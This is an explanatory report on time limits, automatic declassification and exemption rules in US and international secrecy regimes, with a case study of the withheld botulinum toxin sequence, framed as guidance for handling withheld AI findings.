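# Time limits, automatic declassification and appeals in secrecy regimes, and their use for withheld AI findings

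## Why secrecy regimes set limits on how long secrets last

Classification is a formal decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security, and it restricts who may see that information. Declassification ends the restriction. Secrets may need protection for anywhere from a day to a generation, but a classified record does not become public just because its subject no longer matters. An official must declassify it, or a rule must end its secrecy on a set date. Many secrecy regimes therefore limit how long a secret may last and let outsiders ask for it to be released earlier.

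These limits were developed for government files. Companies and governments now face a similar choice over withheld AI findings, which are knowledge produced by or with an AI system that its holder keeps from the public because others could misuse it. The American rules are useful for learning what time limits can and cannot do, because presidents have rewritten them repeatedly since 1951 and the results are on record.

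### Who may classify and who oversees them

The United States has no general statute on classification. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, and the president sets the rules for nearly everything else by executive order, a directive that binds federal agencies. *Executive Order 13526*, which Obama issued in 2009, contains the main rules. The power to classify something for the first time belongs only to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, which excludes most of what a private company discovers on its own. The subject must fall within one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and weapons of mass destruction. The official must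 also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Classifiers have long complained that reasonable people will disagree about where one level ends and the next begins, and in the mid-1990s they assigned 71 percent of classified information to the middle level, Secret.

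Most classified documents never come before one of these officials. Anyone with a security clearance who quotes or summarises classified material in a new document must copy its markings across, which is called derivative classification. They may also take the markings from a classification guide, an agency's written instructions on which information is classified, at what level and until when. Derivative decisions made up 94 percent of the total over six years in the 1990s, according to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, which Congress created to study government secrecy. About three million people could make derivative decisions, while fewer than 5,400 could make original ones. The last government-wide count, for 2017, found 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original.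 Lauren Harper gives these figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026, and adds that the government stopped reporting such totals because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

A document that reuses classified material also takes on that material's declassification date. If the material comes from several sources, the author must use the latest date among them. A memo that draws on nine sources due for declassification in 2030 and one due in 2045 will stay classified until 2045. One official's cautious choice of date can therefore apply to thousands of documents that the official will never see.

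The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which Jimmy Carter established in 1978 within the National Archives, oversees the system. It writes binding directives, inspects agencies and can order them to declassify information they classified in breach of the rules, though they may appeal to the president. It also provides staff for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which decides declassification appeals and approves exemptions from the automatic deadlines. The office's reach is modest. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists five on-site inspections and a review of nine classification guides for the year. Eight of the nine guides were deficient, including one that failed to specify end dates or events properly.

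The National Archives keeps the government's permanent records and houses the National Declassification Center, which coordinates reviews that involve several agencies. Archivists can apply the declassification guides that agencies give them, but must otherwise refer a record back to the agency whose information it contains. Harper, a researcher at the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers referral the main bottleneck in releasing historical records, because the first agency may refer parts of the file to others, and each then does its own review. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, advises the president on what to release and how to improve the system, but cannot release anything itself.

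### Four tools

Secrecy regimes use four tools to stop secrets from lasting forever. They differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

The simplest time limit is an end date set at the start. The official who classifies the information also names the day or event on which classification ends. In the United States, the date is ten years away if the official cannot settle on an earlier one, and it may be up to 25 years away if the information is sensitive enough. The classification then lapses without any further decision, so inaction favours openness. The weakness is that the official choosing the date knows little about the future and has good reason to choose a late one.

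Automatic declassification does not depend on that official's foresight, because a general rule declassifies records once they reach a certain age (25 years in the United States), whether or not anyone has looked at them. An agency that wants to keep something classified longer must claim an exemption in advance, based on an approved ground for withholding information past the deadline. Here too, the secret ends unless those who want to keep it act.

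Review on request reverses that burden. Under mandatory declassification review (MDR), an agency must re-examine a specific classified record when someone asks for it, and a requester who is refused can appeal, ultimately to ISCAP. If nobody asks, the record stays as it is. The requester must also describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort, which is hard for someone who does not know it exists.

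A sunset clause applies to a power or an order, not to a record. Under such a clause, for example, a court order forbidding a company to discuss something ends on a set date unless the responsible authority renews it. The authority may be able to renew the order many times, but each renewal requires a new decision, so the order lapses if no one acts.

American presidents have repeatedly tightened and loosened the time limits on classification. Under Richard Nixon's order of 1972, most documents came out within ten years and sensitive ones within 30, and in 1978 Jimmy Carter shortened these periods to six and 20 years, according to Time's *Carter sets new rules on secrets*. Carter said in his *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065 Concerning National Security Information* (1978) that the government was classifying too much, too highly and for too long. Ronald Reagan's order of 1982 made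 the end date optional and let classifiers write "Originating Agency's Determination Required" instead, a marking with no deadline. By 1992 they were putting it on 95 percent of newly classified documents, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*. Bill Clinton restored the end date in 1995 and added automatic declassification at 25 years, to begin in 2000. Barack Obama kept both in 2009 and added the sentence "No information may remain classified indefinitely", a principle that the White House's *21st Century Government* described as new. His order also ended a policy that had allowed the Director of Central Intelligence to block declassification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*.

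### The case for time limits

Citizens need information to judge government policies, but some legitimate policies would fail if they were public. Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that secrecy can be democratically justified if it is temporary or partial, an argument later writers often return to. Temporary secrecy lets the public hold officials to account later, and partial secrecy lets people debate a policy now without knowing its details. But delay weakens accountability, because after 25 years most of the officials concerned have left office and the public's verdict cannot change the elections held in between.

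Mokrosinska concludes in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that executive secrecy is not made legitimate by the usual defence that the basic interests of the state require it. If that is right, a government that points only to the danger of disclosure has not shown that it is entitled to keep a secret. Time limits and appeals are one way to provide some of the missing legitimacy, because they subject the secret to rules that the public knows and can change.

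The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) makes a more practical case. It describes secrecy as a form of government regulation, but one whose extent and contents the public cannot know. Like other regulation, it tends to accumulate. The commissioners counted more than 1.5 billion pages of government records that were over 25 years old and still classified. They did not mainly blame bad faith, because agencies will always feel that they have better things to do than examine half-century-old papers, and the commissioners thought that they probably should. A system that waits for agencies to act will therefore keep nearly everything secret. The 95 percent figure from 1992 supports this, since almost all classifiers skipped the end date once they were allowed to.

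The commissioners also thought that excess secrecy weakens protection for the secrets that matter. When officials see trivial material marked Secret, they stop taking the marking seriously, and leaking becomes routine. The commissioners therefore proposed a statute under which classification would end after ten years unless the agency certified again, based on a current assessment of the risk, that the particular information still needed protection. After 30 years, all information would be released unless release would demonstrably harm an individual or ongoing government activities. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the system still rests on executive orders that any president can replace.

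The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), an international standard, contains similar ideas. It is known as the Tshwane Principles, after the South African municipality where the drafters finished it. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote it after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. It binds no government. Under Principle 16, no information may remain classified indefinitely, the law should set a presumptive maximum period, and the classifier should name the date, conditions or event that will end the secrecy. An extension past the maximum is allowed only in exceptional circumstances and requires a new decision, by a different decision-maker, with a new deadline. Requiring a different decision-maker is stricter than requiring renewal alone, because the person who first chose secrecy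 has a reputation tied to that choice. The drafters also favoured declassification without review wherever possible, to save labour.

The Principles also allow partial secrecy. Surveillance laws should be public, for instance, but the details of a lawful operation may stay secret at least until it is over. A company in the national security sector may not decide on its own to withhold information on national security grounds; a public authority responsible for national security must authorise or confirm the claim.

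### Disclosures that nobody can undo

The main argument against time limits is that an agency can still release a harmless record it has kept too long, but it can't take back a weapon design it has published. Obama's order reflects this concern by allowing an agency to reclassify information after its official release only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. Agencies will rarely be able to do this for anything posted online.

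The Moynihan Commission found widespread agreement, even among the strongest advocates of declassification, that some information will always need zealous protection. Its examples were sources whose exposure would endanger lives, certain signals intelligence and imagery, details of special military capabilities, and information that would help those seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The section of Obama's executive order that forbids indefinite classification also exempts some information from its 25-year limit on end dates, if releasing it would clearly reveal a confidential human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

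The argument is strong against releasing records that nobody has read, because a box of harmless pages can contain a dangerous one. It is much weaker against a deadline that forces somebody to review the records and decide. Secrecy can also do irreversible harm. If a hazard is already harming people, they cannot take precautions against it without knowing about it, and later disclosure will not repair the injury. For this reason the Open Society Justice Initiative's drafters included information that would help the public prevent or reduce an imminent threat to health or safety among the categories with a very strong presumption of disclosure, whether the threat comes from nature, a government or a private company. The commissioners complained that officials who claimed to manage the risks of declassification were often trying to avoid all risk, and treated a decades-old report on a foreign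 country's politics much as they would treat a weapon design.

### Secrets that protect a plan and secrets that are dangerous as knowledge

Secrecy protects some particular thing, and it loses its purpose when that thing is gone. A war plan is secret because an enemy who read it could prepare, so there is little left to protect once the operation is over or the government has dropped the plan. An informant's identity is secret because exposure could get a person killed, and the danger lasts as long as there is someone to harm. In intelligence work, the content of a report may be harmless, and agencies withhold it because of how they obtained it, as the Moynihan Commission observed.

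Other information is dangerous because of what it enables a reader to do. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition also covers the war plan and the informant's name, but its distinctive cases are things like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these data hazards. He separates them from idea hazards, where an idea creates a risk even without detailed specifications, and from attention hazards, where the harm comes from drawing attention to something already known.

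Time limits suit plans far better than they suit dangerous technical knowledge, and existing rules reflect this. The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles let governments withhold defence plans only while the plans are of operational use. The next category, the production and capabilities of weapons, has no such limit and is subject only to the general ban on indefinite secrecy. Similarly, Obama's grounds for exempting information from declassification at 25 years cover war plans "that remain in effect" and current weaknesses in infrastructure, but information that would assist in making weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to be current. A method for making a pathogen more lethal works just as well after fifty years, and may be easier to carry out by then as equipment gets cheaper.

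Such knowledge can become less dangerous when the world around it changes. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once users have installed a fix. A vaccine may also reduce the danger of knowledge about a pathogen, though less completely. Independent discovery matters too. Unlike a plan, which exists only in the minds and files of those who made it, a fact about biology or mathematics can be found by anyone who does the same work. Secrecy then keeps it mainly from those who have not yet done that work. None of these changes follows a fixed schedule. Both the American order and the Tshwane Principles let a classifier tie release to an event instead of a date, though someone still has to notice that the event has occurred.

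Idea hazards also make oversight harder. A requester has to identify a record to ask for its review, and the Tshwane Principles call for every public body to publish a list of the classified records it holds. Listing a war plan gives away little, but if simply knowing that something can be done is dangerous, the list entry may reveal the dangerous information. American agencies may already refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. The Tshwane Principles would allow this only if the public body shows that confirming or denying would itself risk harm.

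## Choosing an end date or event when information is first withheld

Under section 1.5 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), officials should base the end date or event on how long the information is likely to stay sensitive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which contains ISOO's binding directive on the order, sets out the steps for choosing it.

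The official first looks for a date or event less than ten years away when the information will stop being sensitive. If there is none, the official sets the date at ten years, or at up to 25 years if ten is too short. A negotiating position for a trade conference next spring might stay classified until the parties sign an agreement, while a weakness in a radar that the navy plans to retire in 18 years might get an 18-year date. Information about human sources and weapons design that is exempt from the 25-year limit can stay classified for up to 75 years.

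George W. Bush's 2003 version of the order required officials only to "attempt to establish" a date or event. Obama's version dropped the word "attempt", but officials still don't have to explain the date they choose. They must mark a document only with the reason for classifying it, so a reviewer who finds a 25-year date can't tell whether anyone gave the choice any thought.

An official who carelessly omits the end date can also prolong secrecy. Officials who can't predict when the sensitivity will end should normally set the date ten years ahead. If they leave the date off, a record of permanent value stays classified for 25 years unless someone declassifies it sooner. A new regime could avoid this by giving undated secrets the shortest period.

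Before the date arrives, an official with authority over the information may extend the classification, normally up to 25 years from the date of the record. The official must check that the information still qualifies and make reasonable attempts to tell everyone known to hold it. If no official extends the classification, it lapses. After that, an agency may still reclassify information it has never released, but only one document at a time and with its most senior officials involved.

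### How the date passes into later documents

Most classified documents take their declassification date from a guide or an older document. For documents marked from a guide, the 25-year limit is counted from the date of the new document, not from the day an official first classified the information. Suppose an official classified the range of a missile in 2010. If the guide allows, an employee who mentions the range in a 2026 report could mark that report for declassification in 2051.

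An outdated guide can therefore keep producing new secrets, and the directive requires agencies to review their guides at least every five years. In fiscal 2008, 67 percent of the guides in use had not been updated in more than five years, according to the National Coalition for History. By fiscal 2010 the share had fallen to a quarter, according to *Document Friday* (2011), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Twenty-five agencies then completed the first government-wide review, which covered 3,103 guides. Original classification decisions fell by 42 percent in fiscal 2012, and ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* for that year attributes the drop partly to the review.

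The more recent evidence covers only nine guides, too few to show how common faults are across the government. The Information Security Oversight Office inspected them in fiscal 2024, and they came from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The inspectors found that one guide failed to specify dates or events properly, two did not give a classification level for each piece of information, and two lacked a signature or did not properly identify the responsible official. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the user, who may have no authority to make an original classification decision. The published findings on dates concern only whether a guide specifies them properly, so a guide that gave every entry 25 years could pass on that point.

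### Exemptions that apply from the first day

Some classification guides allow a period longer than 25 years to be set when information is first classified. Normally an agency claims an exemption as the 25-year deadline approaches, when it can see how sensitive the old records still are. The order also lets an agency write an approved exemption into a classification guide if the information is still in active use and the agency told ISCAP of its plan before the panel approved the exemption.

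ISOO (2025) explained in Notice 2025-01 that the exemption applies as soon as someone creates a document using the guide, so the document may stay classified for up to 50 years instead of 25. ISOO reminded agencies that they need the panel's approval to add exemptions to their guides, except in the human-source and weapons-design categories. The panel must also approve an end date or event for each exemption.

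This gives the panel control over the longer period, but it moves the decision to a time when nobody can make it well. After 25 years an agency can check whether a weapon is still in service or an adversary has learned how it works, but an employee who copies a 50-year marking onto a new document in 2026 cannot know what will be sensitive in 2076.

### How often officials chose short periods

Agencies set a period of ten years or less in 70 percent of their original classification decisions in fiscal 2011, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). The share had been 74 percent a year earlier, a record according to ISOO's *2010 Report to the President*. It fell to 48 percent in fiscal 2012, and had been as low as 34 percent in one year since 1996. Even 34 percent was an improvement on 1992, when almost no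 newly classified document had a deadline.

These shares cover only original decisions. Agencies made 127,072 original decisions in fiscal 2011 and about 92 million derivative ones, so the 70 percent figure describes roughly one classification decision in 700. Agencies with thorough guides report almost no original decisions. In fiscal 2012 the CIA reported four, while the State Department reported 39,770, more than half the total. The State Department's decisions can therefore shift the government-wide share regardless of what the CIA does. In *Instead of Ramping Up, Declassification Activity Slowed in 2011*, the Federation of American Scientists had similarly argued that the fiscal 2011 totals did not represent real classification activity.

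The figures also don't show how much thought went into each date. ISOO's *Standard Form 311* (2016), on which agencies reported their decisions, has one box for periods of ten years or less and another for longer ones, so a carefully chosen two-year date goes in the same box as an automatic ten-year date. The form also doesn't separate dates from events. Habit was a problem under the earlier rules. ISOO's *1991 Annual Report* lists, among the marking errors its reviewers looked for, documents that had no deadline even though a specific date or event seemed feasible.

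Setting an early end date may not get a document released. Unredacted called the ten-year category arbitrary and complained that documents were not released when their dates passed, so researchers still had to request them. It wanted declassification to be automatic on the marked date, although it officially already was. Someone still has to find the document, mark it as declassified and make it available to the public. A regime that relies on end dates therefore needs a calendar of them and staff assigned to release documents on those dates.

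### Do secrets last as long as their dates?

An agency that sets a 25-year date assumes it can keep the secret that long. Peter Swire, who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for Obama after Edward Snowden's leaks, doubts this for many intelligence activities. In Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, he argues that secrets that might once have lasted decades now come out much sooner.

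Swire first argues that computing has made secrets harder to keep. The internet lets leakers publish without a newspaper's help, and outsiders can piece together hidden activities from scraps of data, as amateur astronomers have done with spy satellites. Agencies also depend on contractors and technologists who may feel little loyalty to them. Finally, surveillance has changed. During the Cold War, agencies mostly listened to separate Soviet networks from outside. They now break into phones and software that ordinary people also use, where the owners may detect them, and deal with companies that have no history of keeping government secrets.

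The term "half-life" comes from radioactive decay, in which half of a substance disappears in each fixed period. IEEE-USA InSight applies this literally to secrets, using a hypothetical half-life of 18 months. The share still secret after *t* years would then be 2^(−*t*/1.5), which is a quarter after three years and about one in 100,000 after 25. Real secrets don't decay like this because they don't all face the same risk of leaking. A surveillance programme known to thousands of contractors is much more likely to leak than the name of an informant known to three people.

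Swire's evidence is mostly a list of well-known breaches, which can't show how often secrets get out. That would also require a count of the secrets that stayed hidden, which outsiders can't make, and agencies reported 95 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2012 alone. Swire's leading example, the 2015 breach of personnel records on 22 million federal employees and relatives, is also awkward because hackers got the records but the public did not, so the breach did nothing for accountability.

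The argument is most convincing for large computerised programmes. Swire advises officials to ask how a secret operation would look on the front page before they approve it, which is sensible even if nobody can measure a secret's half-life. The argument is less useful for choosing a date, because under the order a leak does not automatically declassify anything, and a document can stay classified long after its contents are widely known. Holders of dangerous technical knowledge should not count on having the full 25 years to prepare a defence.

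### Dates, events and whichever comes first

A fixed date suits information that loses its sensitivity gradually, such as an assessment of a foreign government, or information for which nobody can name an event that would make it harmless. Anyone can tell when the date has passed, so the holder doesn't have to admit that it is time for release, and outsiders who know the date can ask why nothing has appeared. But sensitivity may end years before the date, especially if the official chose ten or 25 years out of habit. It may also outlast the date, for example if the navy keeps the old radar in service.

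An event is better than a date when the sensitivity depends on one identifiable thing, such as a military raid, the signing of a treaty or the release of a software patch. But the event may never occur. If treaty talks collapse, a document withheld until the signing has no set point at which its secrecy ends. The event may also occur without anyone connecting it to the document, because the people who know that the navy has retired a radar, for example, are rarely the people who look after old files.

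A vague event is little better than no limit, since whoever holds the information decides whether the event has happened. When an agency proposes an exemption from automatic declassification, the order requires a specific date or a "specific and independently verifiable event". Section 1.5 doesn't include the words "independently verifiable", but any regime that uses events should require them to be independently verifiable and name the person who will check.

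An event chosen to end secrecy may never happen, so it helps to set a date as well. If a document is due for release when the parties sign the treaty or on 1 January 2032, whichever comes first, failed talks can delay it only until 2032. The American rules include a weak version of this, because neither an event nor a date can normally extend the original period past 25 years. The combination works well for plans and negotiations. It is riskier for knowledge that stays dangerous until a defence exists, because the date may come first. The holder could require both the date and the event to pass before release, but then the information might be withheld forever. A better arrangement is to require someone other than the holder to make a new decision when the date arrives.

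### The botulinum toxin sequence

In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick baby. Their papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires. None of the existing antitoxins had worked in their tests, and they feared that someone might make the toxin before a treatment was available. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, said the plan was to publish the sequence after an antitoxin was developed, but he could not say when that would be.

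The government had not classified the sequence. The journal's editors wrote that federal agencies had approved publication without it, but Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, denied this on behalf of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The government had not reviewed the papers or recommended withholding anything. The California department later admitted that it had wrongly told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the sequence to be withheld.

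The scientists and editors had therefore set up an event-based release among themselves, with no end date and no outside body to check on it. The event was also vague, because the published plan did not specify how good an antitoxin had to be. The California team had already used rabbits to produce one that protected mice, though it was fairly weak.

Other laboratories needed the bacterium to find out whether existing treatments worked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for it in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). In September 2012 Michael Kurilla, a biodefence official at the National Institutes of Health, wrote to Stephen Arnon, leader of the California team, that he was ready to "declare defeat". Researchers elsewhere asked for the sequence but did not get it. One of them, Andreas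 Rummel of Hannover Medical School, said that even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

Once the CDC had the bacterium, its tests in mice showed that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked. GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* reported the result in December 2014. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, told CIDRAP in June 2015 that the California team might have used an older, less potent product, though she called this a guess. The condition for release had probably been met before the journal published the papers, but nobody had done the test that would have shown it.

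Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration released the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. They knew about the CDC's early results and consulted the CDC before the release. The CDC did not publish its full study until June 2015, so until then outsiders could not check the evidence that the condition had been met.

Arnon's team had reason to be cautious. Its own tests had found no treatment that protected against the toxin, and a sequence can't be withdrawn once it is published. Even a journal reviewer who opposed publishing the papers without the sequence thought immediate release was too risky, and suggested waiting a year or two before publishing everything. The more serious mistake was to keep the bacterium from the government laboratories that could test existing treatments. The CDC could do those tests without making the sequence public. Lewis, Millett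 and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that restricting access to the toxin and its sequence also severely limited the number of groups that could work on countermeasures. The secrecy was therefore delaying the discovery of an effective treatment, which would have ended the need for secrecy.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who wrote an editorial alongside the papers, saw merit in withholding the sequence but warned that this would only delay the data's eventual spread. He also complained that scientists had only two options, full publication and formal classification. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, later proposed an option between the two. He thought the journal had been right to publish the warning without the sequence, but that vetted laboratories could have received the sequence in confidence.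 To stop discoverers from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or adding a sunset clause that would require its eventual release. A sunset clause would have set an end date for withholding the sequence even if nobody had ever tested an antitoxin.

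## Automatic declassification at 25, 50 and 75 years

An end date depends on one official's foresight, and many older documents were never given an end date. Section 3.3 of Obama's order therefore sets a general deadline of 25 years, after which most classified records of lasting value are automatically declassified. An agency can keep specific information classified until 50 years, and then until 75, but it normally needs permission each time. The deadline also applies to documents with the old marking "Originating Agency's Determination Required".

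### Which records the deadline covers

The deadline applies to classified records of permanent historical value. These are presidential records and any agency records that the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, has decided to keep permanently. The subject of the record makes little difference. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Declassification Frequently Asked Questions*, the deadline covers even foreign government information and intelligence under special access controls, unless an agency has an exemption for it. The main exception is Restricted Data.

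Temporary records, which the government plans to destroy, can stay classified until their destruction date, or longer if the agency still needs them for its work. The public may therefore never see them.

Some records have no deadline because nobody has decided what to do with them. Under the current text of ISOO's directive (*Subpart D—Declassification* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), the 25-year rule does not apply until the National Archives has scheduled a record for retention or destruction. If the Archives schedules a record as permanent when the information in it is already more than 20 years old, the agency gets another five years. A 1990 report scheduled in 2026 would stay classified until 2031. Likewise, the deadline does not apply to federal records held by contractors until an agency official has determined whether they are permanent federal records. Anyone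 copying the American rule should put a time limit on these decisions, or a backlog could postpone release indefinitely.

### Release without review

Classification ends on 31 December of the year in which the record turns 25. If nobody can readily establish when a record was made, the date of its original classification counts instead. A memo from January 2001 and one from December 2001 therefore have the same deadline, 31 December 2026. The Justice Department tells its reviewers to finish each year's records by 30 September.

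An agency may let its own records lose their classification at the deadline without anyone reading them, provided they contain no other agency's information. If they contain another agency's information, the agency holding them must first refer them to that other agency, which has a limited time to respond.

In practice, an agency with secrets to protect has to read its old files. An exemption covers specific information, so a reviewer must find and mark that information before the deadline. The risk that files will be released unread gives the agency a reason to pay for the review.

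### The nine grounds for exemption

An agency can classify information if its release "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage, but to keep it classified past 25 years, the agency must show that release should "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to cause one of nine harms. Document markings identify the harm by a number after the code 25X. For example, 25X5 refers to war plans.

| Code | What release would do | Limit in the wording |
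|---|---|---|
| 25X1 | Identify a human or nonhuman intelligence source, reveal a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method | A method must be in use, available for use or under development; sources have no such limit |
| 25X2 | Help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction | None |
| 25X3 | Impair American code-making or code-breaking | None |
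| 25X4 | Impair the use of advanced technology in an American weapon | The technology must be state of the art |
| 25X5 | Reveal a formal war plan, or parts of an old plan that survive in an active one | The plan must be in effect |
| 25X6 | Seriously harm relations with a foreign government, or ongoing diplomacy | The harm must be serious |
| 25X7 | Make it harder to protect the president and others with official protection | The harm must be to current protection |
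| 25X8 | Seriously impair emergency plans, or reveal weaknesses in systems, buildings or infrastructure | The plans or weaknesses must be current |
| 25X9 | Break a law or treaty that forbids automatic declassification at 25 years | Depends on the law or treaty |

Reviewers can check whether the limits on war plans, protection and infrastructure are met by finding out, for example, whether a plan is still in force or a building still stands. The limit on intelligence methods is looser, because an agency could describe almost any method it once used as still "available for use".

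The last ground leaves the decision to whoever wrote the law or treaty. Obama's order partly offsets this by having the secretary of state decide when to negotiate changes to agreements that require more than 25 years of secrecy.

### How an agency obtains an exemption

The agency first writes a declassification guide, which lists what reviewers may release and what they must keep classified. It can exempt specific information only on the basis of an approved guide. Each entry must be specific enough for a reviewer to identify the information precisely. ISOO's directive rules out exemptions for general categories or types of document, so an entry could not cover "all cables about intelligence cooperation". The guide must also explain why the information still needs protection and, with few exceptions, give a date or event for its release.

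The agency sends the guide to ISOO's director, who is also ISCAP's executive secretary, between five years and one year before the deadline. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, ISCAP's staff then work on the text with the agency until it meets the requirements or the agency refuses to change it further. The panel's members approve, deny or amend the exemptions, and can order an earlier release date than the agency wanted. An agency head who disagrees can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal. An exemption is valid only if the panel approves it; otherwise the records are declassified on schedule.

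The panel does change what agencies propose. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* (2014) quotes an account of one round in which the panel made certain agencies narrow their proposals significantly and in some cases drop an item. Outsiders can't always judge the result, because a guide may be classified.

An approved guide applies to every record containing the listed information, so the agency doesn't file a new proposal for each document. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means the panel rules on descriptions of information and may never see the records. The agency's own reviewers decide whether a particular page fits the description. A requester who thinks the reviewers got it wrong can ask for a mandatory declassification review, which remains available for exempted information. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort”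 for Declassification Decisions* (2026) explains that the panel's decisions on appeals bind the whole government and that agencies must work them into their guides.

### Exempting a whole file series

An agency can also ask the panel to exempt an entire file series, a set of records it keeps together because they concern the same subject or activity. It must show that the information in the series "almost invariably" falls under one or more of the nine grounds. An agency's files on its paid informants might qualify, for example, because nearly every page could identify someone.

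The proposal must describe the whole series, including the harmless material, and give its date span and volume in cubic feet. The agency must explain how it concluded that the contents are almost invariably exempt. It must also propose a release date no more than 50 years after the records' origin, unless the series almost invariably identifies human sources or reveals key weapon design concepts. The panel can refuse the exemption or choose an earlier date.

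This spares the agency a page-by-page review at 25 years, but it also keeps harmless pages closed along with the sensitive ones. Under the directive, however, the exemption does not cover copies filed elsewhere, which need their own grounds for staying classified, and anyone may still request a review of a particular document in the series. The National Archives calls the arrangement a delay, not an exemption from declassification.

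### Permitted delays

Some records can stay classified past 25 years without an exemption. If an agency keeps related records together as an "integral file block", none of them is automatically declassified until the newest is 25 years old. A block may contain only records dated within ten years of its oldest, so the oldest can stay classified for up to 35 years. The eCFR's *Declassification of National Security Information* (2011), which contains the National Archives' own rules, treats the records of each presidential administration as one block.

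An agency head may also, after consulting the director of the National Declassification Center, delay declassification by up to five years for records in a form that makes them hard to review. This covers fragile papers that need conservation, records contaminated by a hazardous substance, and electronic files that depend on obsolete equipment. If an agency discovers old records that it inadvertently failed to review, it must consult ISOO's director within 90 days and may get up to three years from the discovery to deal with them.

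A referral can add time. Once the National Declassification Center notifies an agency that a record contains its information, the agency has one year to decide, after which that information is automatically declassified. If the notice comes from another agency's central review facility, the limit is three years. Both periods run from the notice, not from the record's 25th anniversary, so a slow referral can delay declassification further.

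### Stricter tests at 50 and 75 years

Exempted records reach another deadline when they turn 50. An agency can propose to exempt specific information again, but only "in extraordinary cases". It has to list its 50-year exemptions separately from its 25-year ones in the guide, and justify each item by describing the damage that release would do. Under ISOO's *Automatic declassification exemption markings*, proposals from intelligence agencies should include a statement of support from the Director of National Intelligence, and those from defence agencies should include one from the secretary of defence. This makes it harder for a records office to renew an exemption routinely.

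At 75 years, all remaining exempted records lose their classification unless the agency proposes to keep specific information secret and the panel formally approves. The same statements of support apply to intelligence and defence agencies. The exemption must have a new date or event for declassification, but the order sets no limit on how late that date can be.

ISOO's *Declassification*, a set of questions and answers for agencies, includes a sample request at this stage. It concerns senior foreign officials who secretly gave the United States information about their own governments between 1935 and 1942. The agency argues that naming them would deter future sources and damage relations with countries whose present governments may not know about the arrangement. It proposes releasing each record no later than 90 years after its date. Any particular date is hard to justify, because a future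 informant might be just as alarmed to see a source named after 90 years as after 75. The date limits how long the secrecy lasts but doesn't mark when the stated harm would end.

### The codes 50X1-HUM and 50X2-WMD

Two kinds of information can stay classified past 50 years without the panel's approval. The code 50X1-HUM covers information that would clearly reveal the identity of a confidential human source or human intelligence source, and 50X2-WMD covers information that would clearly reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An agency has to propose any other exemption at 50 years, but the order itself grants these two, so the president has already made the decision that the panel would otherwise make. They are also the only exemptions that an agency can use without giving a date.

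The 50-year codes, 50X1-HUM and 50X2-WMD, are narrower than the 25-year grounds they resemble. 50X1-HUM covers only the identities of people, while 25X1 also covers intelligence methods, nonhuman sources and relationships with foreign services. 50X2-WMD covers only key design concepts, while 25X2 covers anything that would assist a weapons programme. If a CIA memo names an informant and describes a method of tapping telephone cables, the informant's name remains classified under the order at 50 years, but the agency needs the panel's permission to keep the method secret.

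Because there is no approval step, reviewers make the decision and might apply the codes too broadly. If an agency has not notified the panel that it intends to use the codes, ISOO tells it to refer the information to an agency with the right expertise. For human sources, this is usually the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency or the FBI. The main agency to consult is the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons and the Army for chemical and biological weapons.

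Even this information is automatically declassified at 75 years unless the panel approves an agency's request to keep it classified. Many older documents carry the marking "25X1-human", which had no declassification date. ISOO's *Notice 2012-02* (2011) brought them under the same limit by treating the old marking as equivalent to 50X1-HUM.

### Which agencies hold exemptions in 2026

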